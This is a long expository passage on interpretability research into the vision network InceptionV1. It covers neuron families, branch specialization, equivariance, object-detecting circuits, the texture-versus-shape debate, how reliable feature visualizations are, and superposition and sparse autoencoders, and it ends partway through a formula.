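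InceptionV1's design may make this circuit look tidier than it otherwise would. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network compresses its channels into fewer channels and then applies windows three positions wide, which is already close to a factorization. However, the researchers recovered similar factors in networks without this compression. At least one neuron is an exception to the simple account. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 seems to detect a contrast between textures, but its weights to neuron 70 in mixed3a match those of the high-frequency group. A neuron that detects texture contrast might be expected to excite neuron 70 along the line where the texture changes.

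### From texture to the edges of objects

In photographs, a change from sharp to blurred often marks the boundary between an object and its background. Some neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, use this change to detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries, more than serve any other use the researchers found. The others include neurons for bumps, textures, and shapes resembling lines or curves.

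Neuron 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It receives positive weights from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line. The weights are about the same whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, as expected, since an object can be on either side of its edge. The neuron also draws on edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, any of which could indicate a boundary when the others are missing.

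A boundary running across an object suggests that the object stops there, so some neurons also have negative weights from detectors tuned to that angle. Neuron 314, which responds to a double boundary, is one example.

The weights are good evidence that InceptionV1 uses the contrast in texture, because the boundary interpretation explains both their angles and why they don't depend on which side is finer. They don't show how much less accurate the network's labels would be without that contrast. Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in several other networks, and AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) reports related work in mice.

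### The first 1,056 neurons

The researchers found the high-low frequency detectors while going through InceptionV1's early layers systematically. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. It grew out of Chris Olah's project to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The researchers judged each neuron from its visualization, the photographs that activate it, and its weights. They analysed some neurons in great detail and many others for only a few minutes.

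Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of the 64 neurons in conv2d0, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter article about the survey. Colour-contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Both kinds of neuron are messier than in most vision networks. The researchers suspect that training barely reached the first layer, since InceptionV1 predates methods that made deep networks easier to train.

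The complex Gabors in conv2d1 resemble complex cells in the visual cortex. The layer also contains colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0.

Neurons that detect simple shapes appear in conv2d2. Some detect lines and tiny curves and feed the curve neurons. Others detect corners, diverging lines or, in one case, a very small circle. These neurons still fire moderately when their shape is incomplete. Other neurons in the layer respond to textures, or to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, an arrangement called centre-surround.

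Mixed3a has 256 neurons and much more variety. Its black-and-white detectors respond to the absence of colour, and their circuit is one of the simplest in the survey. Almost all their large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so each computes roughly

NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …)

Such a neuron could help with classes whose photographs are often black and white. Small circle and eye detectors combine early curves with the tiny circle from conv2d2, and triangle detectors combine lines. The name "triangle detector" is somewhat misleading. Triangles activate these neurons most strongly, but later layers seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once or to help find the outlines of convex objects.

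The 480 neurons of mixed3b include boundary detectors, spirals, S-shapes and crude detectors of very small heads. Some respond to fur that parts, like hair on a person's head. These receive positive weights from simpler fur neurons, arranged so that the strands converge. The survey suggests that this circuit probably results largely from the number of dogs in ImageNet.

Many neurons in mixed3b fit none of these descriptions. Some seem to be early versions of detectors for a particular animal body part, but they also respond to many other things. Automatic labelling doesn't easily solve this problem. Network Dissection, a program that matches neurons to labelled concepts, associated neuron 372 most closely with cats, although the neuron appears to detect whiskers that point left.

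### How natural are the families?

The survey described some of its families as probably real, but called many others "categories of convenience" or expressed little confidence in them. It compared the work to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone could explain why the elements fell into groups. Unlike the periodic table, though, the classification might be only one of several reasonable ways to divide up the neurons.

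The positions of neurons within each mixed layer give some independent evidence that the families are not arbitrary. Each of these layers has four parallel branches that cannot exchange information until the layer ends, and the members of an arbitrary family should be scattered across them. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all nine mixed3a neurons that contrast colour with black and white are in the branch with windows five positions wide, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the corresponding branch, which has 96 of that layer's 480 neurons. The researchers calculated that the odds of this happening by chance are less than one in 10⁸ for the colour family and less than one in 10²⁰ for the curves.

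Wide windows may suit certain features, but window size alone does not seem to explain why colour contrasts appear in the mixed3a branch and curves in the mixed3b branch. The two layers are adjacent and operate at the same scale, so if it did, both branches should contain both features. Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces an initial tendency, because neurons in the second half of a branch can build only on what the first half provides.

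The division is less clean when researchers examine directions instead of neurons. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature's positive weight lay in the wide branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated there, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in that branch, and many others were spread across branches. Bozoukov (2025) reports in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that branches also specialize in later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. The sorting into branches is therefore evidence for a few families, especially the curves, but much weaker evidence for the inventory as a whole.

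Gorton's work also suggests that some neurons were hard to classify because they mix several features. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the survey left unclassified, separated into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Neurons assigned to a family can also be mixtures. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, one of the boundary detectors that receive input from the high-low frequency detectors, separated into a general boundary feature and one for boundaries with fur on one side.

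### Copies of the same feature

The families with the strongest case for being real are also equivariant, meaning that transforming the image amounts to swapping one member of the family for another. The ten curve neurons, for example, are approximately equivariant to rotation. Olah and colleagues found several other kinds of equivariance.

A line looks the same after a 180-degree turn and a crosshatched texture after a 90-degree turn, so families of rotated detectors for these patterns need fewer members. Circle detectors occur at many sizes, usually with the small ones in earlier layers. Centre-surround neurons come in different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer. In colour-contrast detectors, hue and angle interact. Swapping the colours in a detector for green on the left and purple on the right gives the same result as rotating it by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated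 copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common, including detectors for dogs' heads that face left and right.

The researchers also include pairs such as long-snouted and short-snouted dog heads. No simple operation on the pixels turns one into the other, so these pairs fit the mathematical definition only loosely. Some of the rotated families are also missing members.

The symmetry extends to the weights. If T is a transformation such as a quarter turn, and a and b are neurons in successive layers, then approximately

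W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two neurons depends on their relative orientation, so it stays the same when both rotate together. The texture groups that feed the high-low frequency detectors have no orientation, so only the arrangement of weights rotates from one detector to the next. The network also uses the reverse of this circuit, in which colour-contrast detectors at different angles around a point produce a centre-surround neuron that responds the same way however the image is rotated.

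When both layers contain rotated copies, the weight between two neurons depends on their relative angle. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from neurons that detect a colour change across the line, whatever the colours, and negative weights from those that detect a colour change along it. The vertical line detector has the same weights turned by 90 degrees. Someone who understands one of these circuits understands most of the other, although a member of a family may have a small exception in its weights.

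Convolution lets InceptionV1 detect a feature at every position without separate copies, but nothing in its design forces it to treat different angles alike. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* confirms that networks can learn equivariance from data alone. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They proved that if a network's overall function is exactly equivariant, and the function determines the weights closely enough, then some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant. This suggests that symmetry in a task tends to appear in the inner layers too, but the theorem doesn't predict InceptionV1's curve family, because InceptionV1 doesn't have to give an upside-down photograph the same label as the upright one.

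Researchers can also use equivariance to look for families without sorting neurons by hand. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) recorded mixed3b's activations on 32 versions of each image, made by rotating and flipping it. She then trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict all 32 sets of activations from those of the original image alone. Each learned feature therefore records how the layer responds as the image rotates. Curve features matched themselves only after a rotation of 360 degrees, while a line feature did so after 180.

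When Gorton grouped the features by similarity, the clusters largely corresponded to the families in the 2020 survey. Her measure treats two features as similar if any rotation or flip makes them match, which guarantees that rotated copies group together but not that curves separate from boundaries or fur. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated these families less clearly. Some of the clusters have no sharp internal divisions. Divots and corners, for instance, form a continuous range from rounded to angular, so a researcher who names them separately has to choose where to divide them.

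### A network with rotation built in

Olah and colleagues worried that they might be fooling themselves after so many hours of looking at neurons, so they made a prediction about a network that didn't yet exist. If InceptionV1's rotated families reflect what the task requires, a network designed to contain rotated copies of its neurons should learn the same features.

Researchers built a network roughly modelled on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet. In half of its neurons, the design forced every feature to exist in 16 rotated copies by giving pairs of neurons equal weights whenever their relative angles matched. The other half had to respond the same way at every angle. Training could still determine what each feature was.

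In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the network learned analogues of several large families, including curves, boundaries, divots and parting fur. The researchers had imposed the rotated copies, so their presence proves nothing. But the design would have allowed 16 rotated versions of almost any feature, which makes it informative that the network learned these ones.

The researchers made no effort to tune the second network, and they describe its accuracy as "abysmal". It shared InceptionV1's training photographs and much of its design, and the researchers matched the two networks' features by looking at visualizations, without a numerical measure of similarity. The experiment therefore supports the large families they named but leaves the smaller ones uncertain. It is hard to attribute the curve and boundary families to the way researchers sorted InceptionV1's neurons, because the second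 network also formed them, under different constraints.

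## Dog heads, cars and other object features in InceptionV1

Over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog. To distinguish a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog, a network has to detect more than the presence of a dog, so training favours neurons that respond to snouts, ears, fur and head shape. Olah and colleagues found many such neurons in InceptionV1.

InceptionV1's object neurons are more controversial than the neurons in its early layers, because a neuron that fires for dog heads may only be detecting fur. Olah and colleagues complain that people talk past one another about this because they lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that correlates closely with an object.

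### Two dog-head neurons

The evidence that neuron 409 in mixed4b detects heads is its visualization, which contains eyes, a snout and fur. The eyes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the first visualization of neuron 143 in mixed4a also contained eyes, and that neuron turned out not to need them. Rewarding differences between visualizations doesn't fully solve this problem. *Feature Visualization* warns that the reward can itself make unrelated details appear, such as eyes. Covering the eyes in photographs and measuring the change in neuron 409's activation would be a better test.

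A second neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its visualization shows a head with impossible geometry, probably because the optimization merges several views into one picture. Similarly, neuron 9 in mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, and its optimized pictures show the variety but don't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

The visualization of the dog-head neuron shows which parts drive its response, and the photographs confirm that ordinary dog heads activate it. Olah and colleagues suggest adding synthetic images of a 3D dog-head model at different angles. Making these images takes far more work than drawing arcs, so they rely more on the weights for neurons like this one.

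### Left-facing and right-facing heads

The circuit behind this kind of neuron spans four layers. Three of them contain two mirrored pathways of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Eyes, snout and fur excite the pathway that matches their arrangement. At each step the pathways also inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the contrast between them. The circuit ends in neurons that have positive weights from both pathways and so respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

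A calculation with invented numbers shows what the inhibition achieves. Eyes and fur look much the same from either side, so a left-facing head will also activate the right-facing pathway a little. Suppose the strengths are 1 and 0.3, and each pathway subtracts the other's strength from its own:

left: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

right: 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0

A later neuron that adds the two pathways gets 0.7. If the same parts are scattered across the patch so that they match both arrangements equally well, and each pathway starts at 1, both subtractions give 0 and the later neuron gets 0. Without the inhibition, it would get 1.3 for the head and 2 for the scattered parts. The real weights are unlikely to cancel this exactly, but Olah and colleagues say that the circuit partly behaves like XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

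InceptionV1 could have used a simpler detector that adds up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appear. That detector would respond to dog heads at any angle, but also to a jumble of parts. The researchers were somewhat surprised that gradient descent produced the more elaborate design.

The positions of the weights also suggest that the circuit detects parts in a particular arrangement rather than a jumble. Some neurons in the circuit respond to a head together with a neck, and they take input from the head detectors only on the side where the head belongs, so a head on the wrong side adds nothing. In the final step, the positive weights extend from the centre of the window in one direction for left-facing heads and in the opposite direction for right-facing ones, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases.

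This account is incomplete. Parts of a head can also influence the later neurons through more direct connections that skip both pathways, so jumbled parts might still produce some response.

### The car detector

A neuron in mixed4c responds to cars. It has positive weights from car window detectors at the top of the area it covers and from wheel detectors at the bottom. If it responded to these parts in any arrangement, its weights would be similar at every position. The circuit doesn't need separate cases for upright and upside-down cars, presumably because photographs seldom show cars upside down, whereas they show dogs facing both left and right.

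Olah and colleagues describe one InceptionV1 neuron as a pure car neuron. Their evidence is mainly the neuron's circuit, and the neuron has not had the months of testing that the curve neurons had. The next layer has no equally pure car neuron, because the network spreads the feature over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs.

### Animal features in one branch

The wide-window branch of mixed3b contains all of that layer's curve-related neurons. *Branch Specialization* traces this kind of sorting back to AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers in half to train it on two graphics processors. One half developed black-and-white Gabor filters and the other developed colour detectors. The same division appeared when researchers retrained AlexNet and when they trained other networks with split early layers, including some trained on photographs of places.

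Branches might create such groups or just make existing ones visible. To find out, the researchers examined the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches. They ignored the signs of the weights and looked for the main pattern in how strongly neurons in one layer connect to those in the other. This pattern separated colour from black and white, so the grouping exists in these layers even without branches.

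The article's evidence for object features was limited because nobody had fully classified the later layers. Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e, with 32 latents active for each activation vector. In mixed4b, the latents concentrated in the wide-window branch mostly respond to animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left. In mixed4c, some respond to poses and others to more general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e, many are specific to one species. Colour features in mixed4d concentrate in the branch whose windows are one position wide.

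He also followed a path from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to one for animal faces in mixed4c, and from there to latents for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. This looks like another union over cases, found by a different method. However, he traced connections by removing a feature and finding what changed most in the next layer, which doesn't show whether the left-facing and right-facing latents inhibit each other.

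In mixed4d, the wide-window branch accounts for about 40 to 60% of each animal-part feature, although it has only 64 of the layer's 528 channels. It is hard to judge how concentrated this makes the features, because Bozoukov describes the measure as a share of the feature's norm, which could mean two things. If the norm is the sum of the sizes of the weights, a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12% in this branch, and 40% is a strong concentration. If the norm is the length of the vector, an evenly spread feature would have √(64/528), or about 35%, and 40% is close to that.

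### Do these neurons detect texture?

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the sceptics' best-known experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They asked people and networks to sort 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time for people and 31.2% for InceptionV1.

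The same paper suggests why a network might not need shape. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. A network may therefore be able to label a dog correctly with little information about how the parts of its head are arranged.

InceptionV1 could still have shape detectors despite this result. The experiment measures which cue the network follows when two conflict, and a network could compute the layout of a head accurately but give fur more weight in its final answer. Researchers have also since questioned the measurement.

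Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed textures still contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the original scoring considered only 16 categories. When they let standard convolutional networks choose among all of ImageNet's labels, the networks identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. They recognised neither in most pictures, and the ratio of two such small numbers is a poor measure of how well a network uses shape. On cleaner images from classes that people can recognise by shape or by texture alone, the averages were 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

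Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of removing cues instead of putting them in conflict. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the pieces, reduced texture by smoothing the photographs with a filter, or removed the colour. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
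|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |

The researchers conclude that older convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape (the shape of parts) and that better training reduces this dependence. The figures are weaker evidence than they look because the treatments were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended equally on both would therefore lose more from the shuffle. The researchers also didn't test InceptionV1.

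Even with those reservations, the results bear on the dog and car neurons. An eye, a snout or a wheel is a local shape, so we would expect a network that depends on local shape to have detectors for such parts. But ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, which cuts a photograph into pieces about 75 pixels wide and rearranges them. For most photographs, it evidently didn't need the whole object to be correctly arranged.

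Doshi, Konkle and colleagues tested arrangement more directly in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant, depending on their order. A model scores only if it names both objects correctly, so it can't succeed by just adding up the parts. Among 86 models, scores ranged from almost zero to near the human level. Two vision transformers with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78%. Training on repainted images, which greatly increases a network's preference for shape in the 2018 test, barely changed this score.

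High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts. For InceptionV1, that evidence has to come from the network itself, and the weights of the dog and car circuits provide some. Measuring the dog-head neuron's response to an image of a dog's head cut into pieces and rearranged would test this more directly than any of these experiments on final labels.

### How far can researchers trust the visualizations?

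Researchers named many of these neurons by looking at optimized pictures, so the accuracy of the names depends on how well the pictures show what activates each neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well such pictures help people predict what activates channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activate a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures as a guide and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with the ordinary photographs. People who knew the optimization technique did no better than those who didn't.

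Part of that gap may come from the test, since the question images were photographs and other photographs resemble them more. One could also object that researchers had recommended visualizations for a different task, separating what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they help with that. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy that still activated the channel more. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell. Participants were right 68% of the time with visualizations, 66 to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference at all. Visualizations helped a little, but had no clear advantage over the other reference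 images.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. They found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and that photographs helped people more than optimized pictures did in every network where they compared the two. With photographs as a guide, people scored around 80%. Scores fell sharply when the question images no longer came from the extremes of a unit's range, which suggests that people can often tell what excites a unit most but are much worse at predicting its ordinary behaviour.

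A mathematical argument suggests that even better visualizations can't fully show what a neuron detects. Suppose two neurons both reach their maximum of 10 on the same image of a dog's head and their minimum of 0 on the same grey square. Bare fur activates the first at strength 1 and the second at strength 8, so the first is a head detector and the second is largely a fur detector. A perfect visualization would still be identical for both. Geirhos and colleagues, who had manipulated InceptionV1's visualizations to show donuts and the Mona Lisa, proved more generally that knowing only where a function is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee a useful prediction anywhere else, unless one already knows that the function is very simple.

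Their finding that unmodified networks process visualizations and photographs differently comes from a test on InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by the optimized picture for each output class with those produced by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a picture optimized for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of unrelated things as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. The experiment used output classes, so it doesn't directly test a picture made for a neuron in mixed4b, but it is a reason not to treat such a picture as a sample of what the neuron normally receives.

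The researchers still recommend visualization, but for forming hypotheses rather than confirming them, and always combined with other evidence such as dataset examples, though others have shown how to manipulate those too. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to improve the pictures. It argues that the hand-designed constraints in earlier methods may introduce biases from outside the network, so it uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep the pictures natural. That should help with the strange geometry, but a more natural picture of what activates a neuron most strongly still doesn't show what activates it weakly.

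Olah and colleagues answer the sceptics differently, by making claims about circuits that could turn out false. Reading the weights doesn't entirely avoid the problem with visualizations, because researchers often use pictures to decide what the neurons that a weight connects detect. Removing a neuron, as Olah did with the detector for right-facing heads and necks, comes closer to an independent check, because researchers can see which animals the network then misclassifies without interpreting a picture.

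## Why one neuron can carry several features, and how sparse autoencoders separate them

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* showed that images optimized to activate the neuron contain cats, foxes and cars, and suggested that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. The optimized images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the neuron responds to some overlooked property that cats and cars share, such as a pair of bright spots where the eyes or headlights are.

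The neuron is therefore polysemantic, so a positive weight from it to a later neuron could pass on information about cats, cars, or both.

### From one car neuron to many dog neurons

In its car circuit, InceptionV1 has separated cars from dogs by layer mixed4c, which has a pure car neuron, but the next layer mixes them again by spreading the car signal over dog neurons. This suggests that a neuron can respond to both cats and cars even after the network has separated them.

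Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest it frees neurons for more important tasks, since the car signal no longer needs a neuron of its own. A later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a layer's features may simply be rotated relative to its neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two features by the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both features affect both neurons, but the directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature exactly. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has no more features than neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons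 arose incidentally, from noise or from a penalty on activity during training.

Researchers need to know how many features there are to show that superposition occurs, and nobody knows this for InceptionV1. They have therefore studied superposition in small artificial networks whose features they choose themselves.

### Three features in two neurons

The simplest useful example has three features, A, B and C, and a layer with only two neurons. The three directions can be spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart:

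A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.866)

C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only A is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot product with A's direction is 1, and its dot product with B's or C's is −0.5. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which correctly gives A a strength of 1 and B and C a strength of 0.

If A and B are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.866). The dot products are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. After ReLU, the readings correctly show which features are present, but those for A and B are only half the true strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel, the activation vector is (0, 0), and no features appear to be present.

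Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the true strengths and the readings. It is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

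The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. The error is then 1 whenever C is active, so the expected error is p.

| Probability that each feature is active | Expected error with three directions | Expected error with two features kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

When features are common, ignoring C works slightly better than storing all three. When each feature is active 1% of the time, storing all three reduces the error by a factor of about 66. Ignoring a feature causes an error every time it appears, whereas overlapping directions cause one only when two features appear at once, which is much rarer.

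*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue has the activation vector (1/3, 0). A salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue has the same vector. If a colour may contain at most two of the three components, salmon is excluded and every vector corresponds to only one colour.

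The same reasoning applies to A and B. If at most two features can be active, the vector (0.5, 0.866) can only mean that both are present at strength 1, even though each dot product is 0.5. The activation vector determines the correct strengths, but a single step of dot products and ReLU doesn't recover them.

A layer with d neurons has at most d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, so larger layers have room for many more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treated each feature as either on or off and worked out how many can be active at once before the simple readout stops identifying them correctly. If the directions for n features are suitably spread, the readout almost always works for random combinations of up to about d/log n active features, ignoring constant factors. If the directions are all equally far from perpendicular,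 it works for every combination of up to about √d active features.

### What training does in a toy model

These calculations show that superposition can be worthwhile, but gradient descent might not find such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their artificial data consist of lists of feature strengths, x. Each strength is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore it:

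h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, as in the example above, and b adds a constant to each result. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all features and training examples, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A floppy-ear detector, for example, would have high importance in a network that has to distinguish breeds of dog.

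In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it represented the two most important ones as perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

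The loss shows why ReLU matters. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, and we add up the losses over each choice of i, the total is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks when the network represents a feature accurately. The second measures interference, which is the false reading that one feature causes in another. Because of the ReLU, a negative dot product adds nothing to the second sum, so the three directions at 120 degrees have no interference when only one feature is active. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, which gives a dot product of about 0.31. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove this false reading, but would also reduce the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained network compensates by making the directions longer.

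With two features and one dimension, the network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was, and trained ten networks for each combination. The best arrangement switched abruptly at certain values, as their calculations had predicted.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained networks also formed regular shapes. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

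Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. For the three directions at 120 degrees, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. A feature that shares a dimension with one pointing the opposite way gets 1/2. Most features in the trained networks clustered at a few such fractions, which correspond to triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers think there is a good chance that this regularity is at least partly specific to the toy model.

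Other groups replicated the basic results. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, also found that the boundaries between arrangements look quite different with other activation functions. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proved that superposition helps in a closely related network, which has no constant b and raises each output to an odd power m instead of applying ReLU. With d dimensions, the network's reduction in error compared with always answering zero is at most proportional to pd without superposition, but proportional to pdᵐ with it when features are rare and numerous enough. For m = 3 and d = 10, the reduction is about 100 times as large with superposition, ignoring constant factors. If m = 1, the network is linear and superposition gives no advantage.

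### Which features share a neuron

The toy model also predicts which features should overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always appeared together and on features that never did. The networks used perpendicular directions, where possible, for features that appeared together, and opposite directions for features that never did.

This fits the car circuit, since a car and a dog seldom occupy the same part of a photograph. It fits neuron 55 less well. Cats and cars would be expected to share a neuron, but cat faces and cat legs often appear in the same picture. They may rarely appear at the same position, or they may share a neuron for some other reason.

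The network described so far has no ReLU in its middle layer, so nothing makes its features align with individual neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron responded to only one feature when features were active at least half the time. As features became rarer, the less important ones began to share neurons, while the most important still had their own. When features were active less than about 8% of the time, every neuron was polysemantic.

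A similar difference in frequency could explain why neurons in InceptionV1's early layers are easier to understand. Edges occur in most parts of most photographs, whereas car fronts are rare. This is only an analogy, though, because researchers have no independent list of InceptionV1's features and so can't measure how often each one occurs.

Networks can still do useful computation when features overlap. In another experiment, a network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two neurons per feature. When features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons gave useful approximations for more than 40 features. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if researchers examine only its strongest activations, but its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. This is one reason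 to collect dataset examples from the whole range of activation, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve neuron 379.

Besides causing occasional wrong readings, superposition made the toy networks more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. An attacker can change many unimportant features slightly, so that their interference adds up in an important one. Adversarial examples in real networks have other good explanations, and the researchers hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to them.

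Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) show in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that overlap between features also affects the weights between layers, creating apparent connections that serve no purpose. They trained a network twice on the same task, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and different random starting weights. The useful connections were positive both times, but the others varied independently. In a more complicated toy network, some accidental weights were as large as useful ones, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that someone who identified every feature correctly could still misread the circuit.

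### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the toy model, researchers know the features in advance. In a real network, they can only record activation vectors and have to work out which directions produced them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions such that each activation vector x is approximately a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction for the input x. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. There are usually several times as many latents as neurons, but most latents have strength zero for any given input.

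Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. It has two parts. The encoder calculates the strengths, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the directions dᵢ. The encoder has its own weights and constants, so it doesn't have to use the same directions as the decoder. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

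|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

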